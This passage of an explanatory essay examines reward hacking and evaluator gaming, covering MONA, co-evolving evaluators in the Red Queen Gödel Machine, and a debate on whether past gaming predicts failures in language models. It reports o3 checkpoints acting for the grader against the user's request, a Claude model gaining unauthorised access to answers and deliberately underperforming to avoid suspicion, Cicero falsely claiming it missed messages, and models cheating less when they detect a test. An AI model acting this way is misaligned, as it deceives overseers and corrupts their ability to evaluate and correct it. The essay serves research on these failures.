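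The overseer's approval is also a proxy. People approved of the robot hand because they could not see that it was hovering, and approving its movements one at a time from the same camera would have rewarded the same mistake. An overseer can also reject a good action. Go players learn to play a shoulder hit only on the third or fourth line from the edge of the board, but AlphaGo's Move 37 was a shoulder hit on the fifth. An overseer trained as those players were might have marked it down, while ordinary RL reinforced such moves because they led to wins.

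MONA therefore excludes strategies whose value the overseer cannot foresee. This might matter very little when an agent edits a company's accounts, because actions that nobody can justify beforehand are usually unwelcome there, but it might matter a great deal in scientific research.

### Improving the evaluator along with the agent

An agent that keeps improving against a fixed evaluator may eventually find a weakness in that evaluator. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which both evolve. It is related to the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which coding agents rewrite their own code, but it also rewrites the AI reviewers that judge some of the work.

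The search could not compare agents if the standard changed constantly, so the researchers divide it into periods and keep the evaluator fixed within each. During each period, the system produces candidate evaluators and tests them on an anchor, a fixed set of examples with trusted answers, such as mathematical proofs graded by people. At the end of the period, a candidate replaces the current evaluator only if it does better on the anchor. If the evaluator is replaced, the system deletes the scores that depended on the old one.

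The system compares cautious estimates of accuracy to avoid promoting an evaluator that was just lucky. Each estimate is the 5th percentile of a probability distribution based on the evaluator's record. An evaluator that was right on 9 of 10 examples gets about 0.64, while one that was right on 85 of 100 gets about 0.78 and wins, although its raw accuracy is lower.

On DeepSWE, a set of long programming tasks, the best agent from this search passed 82.1 per cent of unseen tasks, compared with 75.0 per cent for one from a search with fixed evaluation. The gain is useful, but it comes from one search of each kind, and it is weak evidence about misspecification because both searches could rely on executable tests.

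The experiments with scientific papers are more relevant, since no program can test whether a paper is good. A reviewer from the search with fixed evaluation accepted AI-written papers 1.42 to 1.91 times as often as human-written ones. Iacob and colleagues collected AI-written papers that an earlier reviewer had accepted, and they rewarded later reviewers for rejecting them. The resulting reviewer accepted AI and human papers at similar rates and agreed with the real accept-or-reject decisions 80 per cent of the time.

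The reviewer could have reached equal acceptance rates without becoming a better judge. A quarter of its score came from rejecting AI-written papers, whether or not they deserved rejection, so it could have earned that quarter by recognising the style of AI writing. The correction for one bias is itself a proxy that a search could exploit.

The evolved paper writers raised their average acceptance rate from 21.8 to 40.5 per cent across four AI reviewers. One reviewer came from the system itself, but without it the rate still rose from about 26 to 44 per cent. In mathematics, the best evolved prover averaged 4.33 out of 7, compared with 4.07 for a human-designed system. That lead disappeared when the researchers left out their own evolved grader, with the evolved prover scoring 4.03 and the human-designed system 4.08. No human experts marked the papers or proofs.

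Iacob and colleagues acknowledge that the anchor limits what their evaluators can achieve. The evaluators may drift if the anchor is biased or noisy, and even with a good anchor they learn only the distinctions it contains. An anchor made from single-camera videos of the robot hand would have carried the original mistake into every new evaluator. Hidden tests have the same weakness when the check itself is wrong.

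### How far the old failures predict new ones

People disagree about how much these cases imply for more advanced AI. One view is that many of them were bugs in toy simulators that researchers patched, and that language models have since removed the main cause by understanding what people mean. Krakovna and colleagues raise the first part of this view themselves, the possibility that simulator exploits are amusing but irrelevant to the real world, which has no simulator bugs.

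There is good evidence for this view. In most of the table's cases, a specific and often small change removed or greatly reduced the failure. A language model also knows that hiding litter under a sofa is not cleaning, which an evolved robot could not have learned from any score. This understanding affects the results of training. Giving a model permission to use a shortcut during training reduces how far its misbehaviour spreads, even though the action and the reward stay the same.

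Recent test results are also evidence that cheating does not inevitably increase with capability. In Gray Swan's tests, OpenAI's newest models almost never cheated, and Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 models cheated far less than its older Gemini 3.8 Flash.

The claim about simulators is the weakest part of the argument. The tokamak and Layzell's radio involved real equipment, and neither depended on a software bug. Designers can make false assumptions about real systems too. Krakovna and colleagues add that an agent outside a sandbox may be able to influence the people who judge it. For example, software meant to direct drivers where they want to go could instead nudge them towards destinations that are easier to reach.

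The other side of the dispute accepts that language models understand requests but denies that understanding makes them comply. The o3 checkpoints give direct evidence for this view. The late checkpoint usually broke its promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task, but usually kept it when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, so it must have understood what the promise required.

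Højmark and colleagues also give an example in which a user asked for an odd number but the accompanying data showed that the grader rewarded even ones. The model explicitly set the user's request aside. The researchers chose such transcripts for their clarity, but in tests designed to detect this behaviour, two o3 checkpoints without safety training took actions aimed at the grader in 39 to 42 per cent of transcripts.

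Patching is reasonable for failures that people can see and undo, but a capable model may remove the evidence. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that a Claude Mythos model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers in a task, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". A suspiciously good score led Feldt to the fault in his aircraft simulator. If models learn to avoid such scores, researchers will lose one of the clues that exposed earlier failures.

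Testing weaker systems may not give much warning of this. *Embedded Agency* argues that adversarial failures are especially hard to observe when optimisation is weak, because a system may produce an adversary only once its optimisation is powerful enough, and an adversary has a reason to wait until testing is over. A patch can also move a problem elsewhere. Meta's Cicero, which played the negotiation game Diplomacy, had safeguards to keep its messages consistent with its plans. Dharna and colleagues report that when an honest reply would have exposed a planned betrayal, Cicero sometimes went silent and later falsely claimed to have missed its ally's messages.

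The low cheating rates are the best reply to this second view because they measure what models did, not only what they understood. They are weaker evidence if models behave differently when they do not suspect a test. Fable 5.2 gives a reason to doubt them, since it cheated much less when a prompt announced a benchmark. Results from a test that models could not distinguish from ordinary work would be better evidence for either side than more simulator exploits.

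The acceptable failure rate depends on how much damage a failure does. Sakana AI could apologise for a faulty speed claim and correct it. The tokamak team could retrain their agent because the reactor had survived the first experiment. A developer who relies on patching needs some reason to expect that the first serious failure will also leave a chance to correct the system.
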